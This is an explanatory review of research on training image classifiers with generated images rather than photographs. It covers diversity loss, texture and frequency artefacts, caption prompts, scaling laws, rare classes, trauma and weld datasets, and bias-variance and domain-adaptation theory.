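In two further tasks, training on real images again gave the best results and training on images from Qwen-Image the worst. The first task was object detection, in which a network must find objects and draw boxes around them. The researchers used a segmentation model, SAM3, to label real and generated images in the same way. Average precision (AP), which rewards both finding the objects and placing the boxes accurately, was 20.2 with real training images, 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6.5 with Flux-dev and 3.1 with Qwen-Image. The second task was segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. The average overlap with the correct regions was 75.2% for real images, 49.3% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12.6% for Qwen-Image.

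By contrast, generators that scored higher on prompt following tended to produce class-name images that were worse as training data. This was true for both GenEval, which checks details such as the number, colour and position of objects, and CLIPScore, which measures the similarity of image and text in CLIP's vector space. The result does not show that following prompts is itself harmful, because newer generators also differ from older ones in architecture, training captions and tuning, and thirteen models are too few to separate these influences. A class name also specifies very little, so a generator can follow it perfectly while producing the same picture 500 times.

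### Easy to recognise, poor to learn from

Measurements of density and coverage link the falling accuracy to a loss of variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues computed both from the CLIP features of 100,000 random samples. Accuracy on real photographs was higher where coverage was high and density was low. Many of the worst generators had high density, like the crowded set in the koala example. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 were low on both measures, which suggests that their images had moved away from the real ones instead of crowding among them. SDXL, for example, tended to produce art-like images when the prompt did not ask for a photograph.

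The researchers also found that a classifier trained on real photographs did well on generated images, but classifiers trained on generated images did badly on real ones. Marwood and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the same asymmetry.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let real koalas lie evenly between 0 and 6 and real bears between 6 and 12, so that a classifier trained on photographs puts the boundary at 6. Let the generated koalas all lie between 1 and 2, and the generated bears between 7 and 8. The classifier trained on photographs labels every generated image correctly. A classifier trained on the generated images could put its boundary anywhere between 2 and 7 without making a mistake on them. If it chooses the midpoint, 4.5, it will call a quarter of real koalas bears. (Had the two clusters happened to lie at 3 and 9, the midpoint would have been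 right, so narrow clusters do most harm when they are also off-centre.)

The last column of the accuracy table fits this account. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image was right 97.9% of the time on new Qwen-Image pictures and 9.9% of the time on photographs. It had learned to separate the generated classes, so failed training cannot explain its poor result on photographs. For the classifier trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 79.6% and 45.5%. A generated test set that is easier to classify may therefore be a sign of lower accuracy on photographs.

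### Texture and high frequencies

Besides lacking variety, the generated images may themselves be faulty. Earlier work had found that barely visible generator artefacts could damage details needed to tell similar classes apart, and convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 rely heavily on texture. Adamkiewicz and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on altered images to see which kinds of information widened or narrowed the gap to real training data.

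To isolate shape, they converted every image to a depth map, which records only each point's distance from the camera, and trained and tested a ResNet-50 on these maps. To isolate texture, they used BagNet, a classifier that works on 9-by-9-pixel patches without using their arrangement. The gap was smaller for depth maps than for full-colour images and larger for the small patches. Generators whose images trained better classifiers in full colour also did better on both tests, so shape and texture both matter.

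These results suggest that texture is the weaker part, but they do not show exactly what is wrong with it. The patch classifier would perform worse if fur looked unrealistic, or if it looked realistic but the same on every animal. Depth maps also remove colour, lighting and style, not just texture.

The frequency test instead separates the wave patterns that add up to form an image. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a sky that fades towards the horizon, and high frequencies carry sharp edges and grain. The highest frequency a grid of pixels can hold, the Nyquist frequency, corresponds to alternating light and dark pixels. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and a high-pass filter keeps the high ones.

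The paper's definitions of its high-pass and low-pass images are the wrong way round. It describes the high-pass images as keeping frequencies up to 0.2 of the Nyquist frequency, and the low-pass images as keeping those from 0.8 upwards. But it also treats low-pass filtering as removing fine detail, so either the labels or the inequality signs must have been swapped. If the signs were swapped, the filters kept much wider bands, with the high-pass images keeping frequencies from 0.2 upwards and the low-pass images keeping those up to 0.8. The exact cut-offs are therefore uncertain, but the results are still clear enough to interpret. The gap between generated and real training data was about as large on low-frequency images as on ordinary images, and it was larger on high-frequency images.

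### How much detail the encoder loses

The compression step in latent diffusion is an obvious possible cause. In their encoder test, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers on real photographs that had only gone through an encoder and decoder. They repeated this test with the filtered images. They tested all classifiers on photographs that had not gone through the encoder and decoder, applying the same filter where necessary.

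| Frequencies kept | No encoder | SD 1.5 encoder | SDXL encoder | Flux encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.0% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| High only | 51.6% | 37.6% | 37.1% | 37.7% |
| Low only | 64.5% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 63.4% |

The Stable Diffusion 1.5 encoder and decoder reduce classification accuracy by 14 points on high frequencies but only 1.4 on low ones. The drop on complete images is only 2.5 points, presumably because a classifier given all frequencies can use shape and colour when the fine detail is unreliable.

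The encoder does not explain why newer generators do worse. Flux's encoder causes about the same loss as Stable Diffusion 1.5's, yet classifiers trained on Flux-dev images scored 26 points lower on photographs than those trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. The encoder also accounts for only a small part of the total shortfall. Classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images scored 27.5 points lower than those trained on real photographs, eleven times the loss from the model's encoder and decoder alone.

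### What captions recover

The figures above for individual generators all come from class-name prompts. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also tested detailed captions. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-nano, describe the foreground, background and all visible objects in each real training photograph in two or three sentences, then used the class name followed by this description as the prompt. With these prompts, accuracy on real photographs rose, and some newer generators, including Qwen-Image and Flux-schnell, became good sources of training data. The project page therefore limits the claim of a decline to simple prompts.

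The added variety seems to come mainly from the captions. One trial used five images from each of 100 captions per class, instead of one image from each of 500. The generators that had benefited most from captions then gained less from a larger training set. With these models, reusing a caption with new random noise evidently adds less variety than using a new caption.

Captions improved results on depth maps and low-frequency images but helped little with the 9 by 9 patches or high frequencies. This is plausible because it is much easier to describe a koala behind leaves in a sentence than to specify the grain of its fur.

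The effect of captions on density is less clear, because the paper contradicts itself. According to its results section, captions raised coverage and lowered density. According to its discussion, they raised both, and its introduction associates them with high density and low coverage. Zhang and colleagues, using other datasets and another feature network, found that both measures tended to rise as prompts became more detailed, so the rise in coverage is better supported than either change in density.

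The captions in this experiment were a best case because they described the photographs that the generated images were meant to replace. Someone with no real images would have to invent the descriptions. Zhang and colleagues had a language model do this, expanding each short prompt into many different ones of up to thirty words. Coverage improved in most cases, especially for the shortest prompts, but density and precision fell because the language model added details that the real images did not contain. They evaluated the images, not classifiers trained on them.

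The evidence for the decline also comes from a fairly narrow test of 200 classes with 500 images each. Some of the loss may come from ambiguous class names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. The test included only openly available generators, the newest from August 2025. They all ran at the same low guidance scale of 2.0 for 50 steps, except for the compressed models, which ran for fewer steps. Low guidance favours variety, so the usual higher settings would probably give worse results. But the best value may differ between generators, and a separate search for each one could change their ranking.

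## Accuracy on real images after training on generated ones

A generator can always make more images, so the harm from its faults depends on how accuracy on photographs changes as the training set grows. More computing can make up for the faults if accuracy keeps rising, but not if it levels off early.

### Accuracy and the size of the training set

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, compared generated and real training sets of many sizes. They made ImageNet images with Stable Diffusion and with versions of two other generators, Imagen and Muse, that had learned from internal data at Google. They trained a ViT-B, a classifier of the transformer type, on each set and measured its loss on real ImageNet photographs. Between 125,000 and 4 million generated images, the loss followed a power law,

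$$L_D\propto D^{-k},$$

where $D$ is the number of training images. Each doubling of the set multiplies the loss by $2^{-k}$, which is a cut of 19% if $k=0.3$ and of 7% if $k=0.1$. Even the best generated sets had a clearly smaller $k$ than photographs.

Accuracy on real images depended heavily on the generator's settings. Training on 1.3 million Stable Diffusion images gave 31.2% accuracy with class-name prompts at a guidance scale of 7.5, and 47.8% with the same prompts at a scale of 2.0. Accuracy was 55.0% when the prompts also contained captions of real ImageNet photographs. Training on Imagen images at a scale of 1.5 gave the highest accuracy, 61.5%.

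The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a second set of test photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. The guidance scale was 2.0 in the two columns with captions and 7.5 in the last column.

| Training images | Photographs | Imagen, captions | Stable Diffusion, captions | Stable Diffusion, class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 36.3% | 29.1% | 22.5% | 20.6% |
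| 250,000 | 45.1% | 35.6% | 29.5% | 21.6% |
| 500,000 | 55.7% | 42.4% | 36.7% | 23.4% |
| 1 million | 66.7% | 51.1% | 45.3% | 25.2% |
| 4 million | – | 57.6% | 52.7% | 25.8% |
| 64 million | – | – | 55.0% | 26.9% |

Training on all 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs gave 68.8% accuracy on real images. Training on 64 million Stable Diffusion images generated from captions gave slightly lower accuracy than training on half a million photographs. When the images were generated from class names with strong guidance, making the training set 500 times larger raised accuracy by only six points.

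The improvement slowed beyond 4 million images. Fan and colleagues suspected that ViT-B was too small to learn from so much data, and a larger classifier delayed the slowdown until about 8 million. Repeated captions may also have contributed, because 64 million images from 1.3 million captions means about 50 images per caption. The experiment does not separate the effect of repetition from that of classifier size.

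The averages also hide large differences between classes. Classes whose generated images were easy to recognise improved faster as the set grew, and for some of them generated images gave a larger $k$ than photographs. Performance stayed poor at every set size for classes that Stable Diffusion drew wrongly. Surprisingly, variety within a class had almost no relation to $k$, even though variety mattered a lot in other experiments. Fan and colleagues suspect their measure of variety was too noisy for single classes. When they compared whole training sets, accuracy was lower if either recognisability or variety was too low.

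### Generating harder images

One response to these diminishing returns is to generate only images that the classifier still finds difficult. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, measured difficulty by the entropy of the classifier's predictions,

$$H=-\sum_y p_y\log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability given to class $y$. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 prediction has 0.06. At each denoising step, their program estimates the finished image, runs the classifier on it and moves the image slightly in the direction that raises $H$. The prompt keeps the image in its class. Training starts on ordinary generated images, and the program adds a batch of hard ones whenever accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving.

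In a test on ImageNet with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a ViT-B, 640,000 images generated during training and guided toward high classifier entropy gave better accuracy than 13 million made in advance, with the number of training steps held equal. In a longer run, 9.1 million guided images gave 55.1% accuracy, compared with 54% for the 64 million images that Fan and colleagues prompted with class names. The method therefore requires much less generation overall, even though each image takes 1.8 times as long to make. Accuracy was still well below the 82.6% reached by training on photographs. Pushing the entropy too high also lowered accuracy, probably because the generator then produced odd, misleading images.

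The classifier was trained only on generated images, but a validation set of 50,000 labelled photographs was used to decide when to add images. Its accuracy on 1.3 million other photographs was 55.7%, so it had not simply adapted to the validation set.

Generated images come much closer to matching photographs as training data when the aim is to learn general visual features. Fan and colleagues froze their trained networks and fitted only a new final layer, using real training images from 15 other datasets, such as foods, cars and satellite pictures. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs averaged 77.2% accuracy, while those trained on the best Stable Diffusion set, with 4 million images, averaged 75.8% and did slightly better on cars (63.3% against 62.5%). A network trained on generated images apparently learns useful shapes and textures but misplaces the boundaries between classes, which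 a modest number of photographs can correct.

### Sketches, cartoons and difficult photographs

Training on generated images sometimes gives better accuracy than training on photographs when the test images differ from ordinary photographs. Fan and colleagues tested their classifiers on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions, on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings, and on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong. The two generated sets in the table come from Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 2.0.

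| Training set | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million photographs | 68.8% | 18.7% | 42.2% | 31.2% |
| 64 million images, captions | 55.0% | 16.0% | 53.2% | 32.2% |
| 64 million images, 80 prompt templates | 49.6% | 11.5% | 69.3% | 44.7% |

The same pattern appeared when Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained a classifier on their harder generated images. It beat one trained on photographs by 12.6 points on ImageNet-R and 3.5 points on ImageNet-Sketch, but lost by 16 points on ImageNet-A and by more than 21 points on ImageNet-V2.

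The 80 templates, which come from CLIP, include requests for sketches, cartoons and sculptures, so these test sets are less of a shift for a classifier trained on the resulting images. The size of the generated set was not the main reason for the results, since training on one million template images already gave 52.9% on ImageNet-R. The generated sets did worse than real images on difficult photographs, where they had no such advantage. A generator can therefore supply drawings for a classifier that will be used on them and has few in its real training set, but these results don't show that generated images make classifiers robust in general.

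### Generators conditioned on real images

A generator can also receive much more information about the real training set than a class name. Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026), in *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, trained diffusion models from scratch on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 130,000 photographs. An existing encoder network turned each photograph into an embedding, or feature vector, and the diffusion model learned to produce an image from that embedding. After training, the model used each photograph's embedding and fresh random noise to produce new images with similar content.

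An embedding from the encoder DINOv2 has 768 numbers and can record the animal's pose, the background and the composition as well as the kind of animal. A class label only identifies one of 100 classes, each with about 1,300 photographs. Generating images from the embedding of each photograph in turn therefore reproduces much of the variety of the real set, including its unusual cases.

They trained a ResNet-50 on each generated set and tested it on real images. Training on the photographs gave 77.3%.

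| Source of the embedding | Same size as the real set | Four times the size |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.4% | 79.3% |
| DINOv3 | 70.0% | 78.8% |
| CLIP | 67.3% | 76.3% |

Training on images generated from DINOv2 or DINOv3 embeddings gave higher accuracy than training on the real photographs once the generated set was three times as large. Images from a diffusion model conditioned only on class labels gave at most 68.5%. Embeddings helped little when the generated set was the same size as the real one, and the CLIP version then scored below 68.5%. The advantage of embeddings came from the larger sets, which continued to add useful variation.

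The result is impressive for generated-only training, but the method still relied on photographs. It used each one twice, once to train the generator and once as a source of embeddings. The encoders had also learned from image collections far larger than ImageNet100. Mixup, a standard technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels, raised the real baseline to 81.6% with the same photographs, above every generated-only result. The larger generated sets may also have benefited from more training steps, since the paper describes a fixed training recipe and no control for the number of steps.

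### Photographs from the generator's own training set

Text-to-image generators learn from photographs, some of which show the very objects a user wants. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier comparisons unfairly favored generated images, because researchers compared images generated for the right classes with large, general collections of photographs. A fairer comparison would search the generator's training collection for relevant photographs and train on those.

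The argument starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Images produced from a dataset cannot contain more information about the world than the dataset and any other inputs to the process. They could still be more useful for training if the generator presented that information in a better form, and the experiment tested this possibility.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned images. For each of five classification tasks, Geng and colleagues generated one training set with Stable Diffusion and built another from photographs in LAION-2B, which they found by searching captions for the class name or by comparing CLIP vectors. In both sets, they kept the 30% of images in each class that best matched the class name according to CLIP, and they removed photographs that duplicated test images. They then used each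 set to fine-tune (continue training) a CLIP image encoder.

The clearest case was FGVC-Aircraft, in which a classifier must tell aircraft models apart. The original encoder reached 64.9% accuracy with a new final layer fitted to the task's real training photographs. Fine-tuning the encoder first on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, while fine-tuning it on 139,000 retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved photographs. On the other four tasks (ImageNet, textures, cars and flowers), retrieved photographs worked as well as generated images or better. Fine-tuning on generated images sometimes made the encoder worse than it was before.

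The encoders trained on the 500,000 generated and 15,000 retrieved aircraft images reached similar accuracy, about 72%, when the researchers fitted a new final layer to real photographs. Without that step, the encoder trained on generated images reached 28.9%, compared with 39.5% for the one trained on retrieved images. Geng and colleagues think this gap arose because the generated aircraft looked broadly right but had wrong details. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but many of the generated A320s did not. Such images can adapt an encoder to aircraft in general without teaching it to tell aircraft models apart.

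One experiment tried to separate the effect of wrong content from that of faults in fine detail by adding noise to the retrieved photographs and having Stable Diffusion remove it. Training on the resulting images lowered accuracy on aircraft even when little noise was added, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed until the strength setting reached 0.5. At that strength the photographs had many artefacts but still showed the correct engines, and they remained much better training data than fully generated images. Both kinds of fault therefore lower accuracy, and wrong content accounts for a large part of the gap on aircraft.

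The test covered only three early versions of Stable Diffusion, because no other modern generator had public training data at the time, and it fine-tuned only CLIP. Newer generators might draw engines more accurately, but they have tended to produce worse training sets when prompted with class names. The comparison is also impossible when the generator's training data is private, and lack of access to that data is one of the main reasons for using generated images.

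The ImageNet100 experiment of Karthikeyan and colleagues comes closest to contradicting the conclusion of Geng and colleagues. Its generator was trained only on the photographs in the comparison, yet training on the generated images gave higher accuracy than training on those photographs with the same recipe. This suggests that generation can put existing information into a more useful form. But Mixup did so more effectively and with almost no extra computation, so the experiment doesn't overturn the conclusion. To do that, generated images would have to beat retrieved photographs on tasks like those Geng and colleagues used.

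### Adding generated images to real ones

Even weak generators can help in mixed training, because their images only have to add something to the photographs, not replace them. In the ImageNet100 experiment, training only on images from the class-conditioned model never gave accuracy above 68.5%. When Karthikeyan and colleagues added its images to an equal number of photographs, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.6%. Adding twice as many images conditioned on DINOv2 embeddings raised it to 82.2%, which is 0.6 points better than using Mixup on the photographs alone. They did not try Mixup and generated images together.

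The benefit depends heavily on how many real images there are. Fan and colleagues tested this by training CLIP models from scratch on captions from LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-2B. They paired each caption with its original photograph, a Stable Diffusion image generated from the caption, or both. When a caption had both, the training program picked one at random each time. The table gives the models' average accuracy on 15 classification tasks without further training for those tasks.

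| Captions | Generated only | Real only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| 2 million | 12.9% | 17.6% | 25.7% |
| 4 million | 21.0% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| 8 million | 27.4% | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| 16 million | 33.9% | 49.8% | 51.9% |
| 128 million | 42.9% | 62.3% | 63.4% |
| 371 million | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

At one million captions, adding a generated image to each caption raised accuracy by 6.6 points, while doubling the number of real image-caption pairs raised it by 7.7. At eight million captions, generated images gave about half the benefit of doubling the real data, and at 371 million they made little difference. The final average also combines gains on some datasets with losses on others. Generated images raised accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, from 43.9% to 52.2%, but lowered it on flowers from 67.0% to 61.6%.

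Generated images can lower accuracy when relevant photographs are already plentiful. When Geng and colleagues added increasing numbers of generated aircraft images to their 139,000 retrieved photographs, accuracy fell clearly below that from training on the photographs alone.

A much smaller experiment tested human pose estimation, in which a network finds people and marks their joints. In *When Does Synthetic Pose Data Help?*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 1,589 photographs, and it reached an average precision of 0.746 on 280 others. Adding 479 generated images raised this to 0.761, while training on the generated images alone gave 0.449. They ran each version once, so the gain of 0.015 could easily be chance. The larger set also had more training steps, and the researchers do not treat the gain as established.

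The order of training may also matter. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models (2025)* compared two ways of combining 66,000 real chest X-rays with 565,000 generated ones. Training first on the generated X-rays and then only on the real ones worked better than mixing them all together. A plausible reason is that the last stage corrects errors the model learned from the generated images, whereas in the mixture generated images outnumber real ones by more than eight to one throughout training.

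### Rare classes

Shortages are often confined to some classes. In their 2023 work on ImageNet-LT, the unbalanced version of ImageNet, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues generated enough images to bring every class up to 1,300. They gave the generator a prompt, a random photograph of the class and feedback from a classifier already trained on the real images. The feedback raised the entropy of the classifier's predictions, as in their later generated-only method. The direction in which each denoising step moves an image $x$ was

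$$\nabla_x\log p(x)+\gamma\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)+\omega\,\nabla_x H(f(x)).$$

The first term keeps the image realistic, the second keeps it in class $y$, and the third makes it harder for the classifier $f$ to recognize. The balance between the terms is set by $\gamma$ and $\omega$. For the class "African chameleon", a large $\gamma$ gave typical portraits and a large $\omega$ gave unusual ones, the most extreme of which no longer looked like chameleons.

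The table compares this method with two that used no generated images. All three use the same type of classifier. Balanced softmax adjusts the loss for class size, and GLMC trains on blended images. "Rare" classes have fewer than 20 photographs, and "common" ones have more than 100.

| Method | All classes | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced softmax, no generated images | 51.0% | 60.9% | 32.1% |
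| GLMC, no generated images | 57.2% | 64.8% | 42.2% |
| Generated from text prompts | 57.9% | 64.8% | 50.3% |
| Generated with photographs and entropy feedback | 64.7% | 69.8% | 59.1% |

Training on images generated from plain prompts raised accuracy on the rare classes by eight points over GLMC, and adding feedback raised it by almost nine more. Some of the improvement came from the training procedure, since making every batch half real and half generated added nearly four points.

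The feedback also lowered coverage from 0.72 to 0.61. High coverage evidently matters less when the training set already contains real images, and difficult examples near the boundary between classes may then be more useful.

The generated images helped less when the classifier started from CLIP's weights, which were a stronger starting point. They raised accuracy on rare classes from 59.3% to 64.3%, but overall accuracy stayed at about 77% and accuracy on common classes fell by almost a percentage point. On Places-LT, a similarly unbalanced dataset of 365 scene types, accuracy on rare classes was 40.0% with generated images, against 36.1% for the best method without them.

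Feedback also helped with rare combinations. The NICO++ dataset has photographs of 60 kinds of animal and object in six settings, such as grass, water or dim light, but some combinations have no training photographs. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues generated 229,000 images to even out the groups. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 35.0% to 49.2%, while average accuracy stayed at 85.3%. The best method without generated images reached 43.3% on the worst group. Images generated from text prompts alone raised the average slightly but left the worst group at 32.7%. Supplying the missing combinations was therefore not enough, and the gain came from images that were hard for the classifier.

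### Five tasks with trauma images

The datasets so far mostly show common objects, which appear in great numbers in generators' training data. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) studied images of injuries after a disaster, as a rescue robot might see them, which are rare in image collections. They had 362 pictures of 211 actors and medical manikins with simulated wounds. Four hours of staging typically produced only 8 to 16 usable pictures. The five tasks were to recognise severe haemorrhage and injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs.

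The researchers used seven generative methods to expand the training set to 2,000 images per class. Their baseline was AugMix, which distorts and blends copies of the real pictures. They measured recall, the share of a class that the classifier finds, and averaged it over the classes of each task. Training on the real pictures alone failed because the classifier always chose the most common class.

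No generative method consistently beat AugMix, whether the model was a small classifier trained on DINOv2 features or a ResNet-50 trained in full. The table shows the ResNet-50's change in recall relative to AugMix, averaged over the five tasks.

| Method | Input when generating | Average change (points) | Range over the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | Features of a real picture | +6.7 | −4.2 to +32.6 |
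| Image-to-image with DreamBooth | A real picture with added noise | +4.2 | −0.9 to +9.3 |
| Image-to-image | A real picture with added noise | +3.8 | −9.7 to +21.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | Random numbers | −2.2 | −20.5 to +8.6 |
| DreamBooth | Text | −2.2 | −8.2 to +2.3 |
| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | Text | −4.7 | −9.5 to +0.1 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | Text | −13.7 | −26.9 to +4.7 |

The three methods that started from a real image did better than AugMix on average, and the other four did worse. But these differences are unreliable because each task had only about a hundred validation images and a single split between training and validation. Most of IP-Adapter's advantage comes from the head injury task, and without that task its average advantage is close to zero.

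The results were unstable, as shown by OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5, the only one of the seven generators not adapted to the real pictures. Its images gave an unusually high recall of 82.5% for haemorrhage with DINOv2 features, but were 15 points worse than AugMix on the same task with the ResNet-50.

The researchers also varied the ratio of real to generated images for three of the methods. The figures are average recall over the five tasks.

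| Generated images per real one | gpt-image-1.5 | IP-Adapter | Image-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.6% | 62.1% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 61.2% | 60.6% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 58.0% | 58.2% |

Each method had a different best ratio, but all three did worse at ten generated images per real one than at equal numbers.

To find out why the images helped so little, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues hand-picked about 50 good ones from each of five methods and tested classifiers trained on real pictures with AugMix on them. Recall was between 11% and 45% higher on the generated pictures than on comparable real ones. The generated wounds tended to be clean, well lit and typical, while real ones might be dirty or half hidden. Adamkiewicz and colleagues' generated images of ImageNet classes were too easy in the same way.

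Accuracy on generated images still gives some indication of accuracy on real ones. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) used four recent generators to make 32,200 counterparts of real ImageNet images. Across many ordinarily trained networks, those that made more errors on generated images also tended to make more on real ones. A generated test set may therefore help to rank classifiers, but its scores should not be used in place of real test accuracy.

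Because they had extremely few trauma pictures, the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of robotic welds. A classifier trained on 2,000 real images per class reached a recall of 77.5%. They then kept only 500 real images per class and used each method to bring the total back to 2,000. Recall with the generative methods was between 75.4% and 77.8%, so generated images replaced three quarters of the photographs with little or no loss. Recall with AugMix, which needs no generator, was 80.5%.

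### What separates gains from losses

Adding generated images to the training set can improve accuracy when real images are scarce. For ImageNet, Fan and colleagues put the useful range below about 500,000 real photographs. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), describes similar gains for military vehicles, where researchers added simulated or generated pictures to a handful of real ones. But scarcity doesn't guarantee a gain, as the trauma tasks show. A subject with few photographs for training a classifier often has few for training the generator too.

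The generator must therefore be able to draw the details that define the task's classes. Stable Diffusion could draw a recognisable aeroplane, which was enough to adapt an encoder to aircraft but not to teach it to distinguish two aircraft models. In the trauma study, methods whose images were closer to the real ones in DINOv2's feature space generally gave better results. The images also need to be varied and somewhat difficult, because near-copies and easy portraits add little.

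The most consistent difference between the better and worse results is that the better ones used real information during generation, such as a caption, an embedding, a photograph or feedback from a classifier trained on photographs. *SynGallery (2026)* tested this for painting recognition, using gallery scenes rendered from catalogue photographs. With 12,403 training images, training on the renders scored 73.5 on a measure of precision, compared with 67.2 for training on the catalogue photographs. The renders showed each painting from several viewpoints, which the photographs did not.

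Anyone who has these photographs can train on them directly, so the fair comparison is with the same photographs plus a simple method such as Mixup or AugMix. Adding generated images to the photographs did slightly better than such methods on ImageNet100, but generated images did worse on the welds. When people cannot share the originals, training only on generated images remains the obvious choice, but a generator trained on few pictures may reproduce them. In the trauma study, 1.3% of StyleGAN2's haemorrhage images were closer to a training picture than any two real pictures were to each other.

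## When generated data can help in theory

Adding generated images tends to help when photographs are scarce, and does little good or some harm when photographs are plentiful. Generated images reduce a model's random error, which comes from having a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows. But they also add systematic error, or bias, which comes from training on the wrong distribution and stays the same however many images the generator makes. They therefore help only when they reduce random error by more than they add systematic error.

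### Estimating an average

The simplest case is estimating one number, such as the average brightness of koala photographs. Suppose there are $n$ real measurements and $m$ generated ones, all independent and with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the generated ones are too high by $b$ on average. The average of all $n+m$ measurements has an expected squared error of

$$\left(\frac{mb}{n+m}\right)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}.$$

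The first term is the squared bias and the second is the random error. With $\sigma=1$ and $b=0.1$, the formula gives these values.

| Real samples | Generated samples | Squared bias | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.0081 | 0.0010 | 0.0091 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 |

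The error is lowest when generated samples make up a share $\sigma^2/(2nb^2)$ of the total. With 100 real samples, that share is one half, so the best number to add is 100. With 50 real samples or fewer, every further generated sample lowers the error. With 1,000, the best number to add is about 53, which lowers the error by only 2.5%, and adding more than about 111 makes the estimate worse than using none.

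Giving the generated samples less weight avoids this harm. With unlimited generated samples and the best weight, the error is 0.0050 for 100 real samples and 0.0009 for 1,000. But the best weight depends on $b$, and estimating $b$ requires real samples.

A classifier is much more complicated than an average. A generator may draw koalas well and hammers badly, so a single number can't describe its bias. Generated images also tend to vary less than photographs, while the formula gives both the same spread. A generator that always drew the same perfectly average koala would have $b=0$ and would improve the estimate of the average, but a classifier could learn very little from it. Images generated from captions of the real photographs are also not independent of those photographs. Some biases do no damage, because a classifier only has to put each image on the right side of a boundary.

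### The best ratio of generated to real data

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, found a similar trade-off for kernel ridge regression, a method of fitting a smooth function to data. They assumed an unlimited supply of generated data and pulled the fitted function towards the generator's version with adjustable strength. The best number of generated samples then grows roughly as $N^{3/4}$, where $N$ is the number of real samples, so it increases only five or six times when the number of real samples increases tenfold. The sign of one exponent differs between their error bound and their formula for the optimum, but the power is between 0.71 and 0.78 with either sign.

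They tested the prediction on brain scans by training a network to outline multiple sclerosis lesions. They started with 100 real scans and added between a quarter and eight times as much generated data. As they added more, the loss on real validation scans fell and then rose, whereas adding more real scans kept lowering it. The rise was steeper when they left noise in the generated scans. The generator had learned from other real scans in a very large clinical collection, so part of the benefit probably came from those.

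Shidani and colleagues suggest adding up to twice as much generated data as real. That advice rests more on their experiments than on the formula, whose result depends on the units of measurement. In one case the formula gave a best ratio of 1.96, close to the observed 2, but after the usual rescaling of pixel values it gave 0.12.

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the same conflict for a model trained in small gradient steps. Updates from generated samples repeatedly move the weights towards the generator's version of the relationship, and this drift can outweigh the benefit of a larger sample.

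### Bounds based on the distance between distributions

A more general result applies to any classifier, including a neural network. Let $P$ be the distribution of real images and $Q$ that of generated ones, and suppose for now that the same rule assigns the correct labels in both. Define the distance between them as

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_B\,|P(B)-Q(B)|,$$

the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set $B$ of images. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same image. If $E$ is the set of images that a classifier gets wrong, its real error is $P(E)$ and its generated error is $Q(E)$. Since $E$ is one of the sets $B$ in the definition,

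$$P(E)=Q(E)+\big[P(E)-Q(E)\big]\le Q(E)+d(P,Q).$$

If the labelling rules differ, for example because the generator draws a car for "beetle", the bound needs an extra term for the probability that the two rules give an image different labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved such a bound, with twice the distance, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009). *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) treats both the distance term and the extra term as necessary for a meaningful bound.

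The bound can also be rearranged to give a minimum for the sum of the distance and the labelling term. The classifier that Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained on Qwen-Image pictures had an error of 2.1% on other pictures from that generator and 90.1% on photographs, so the sum must be at least 0.88. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the minimum is 0.34.

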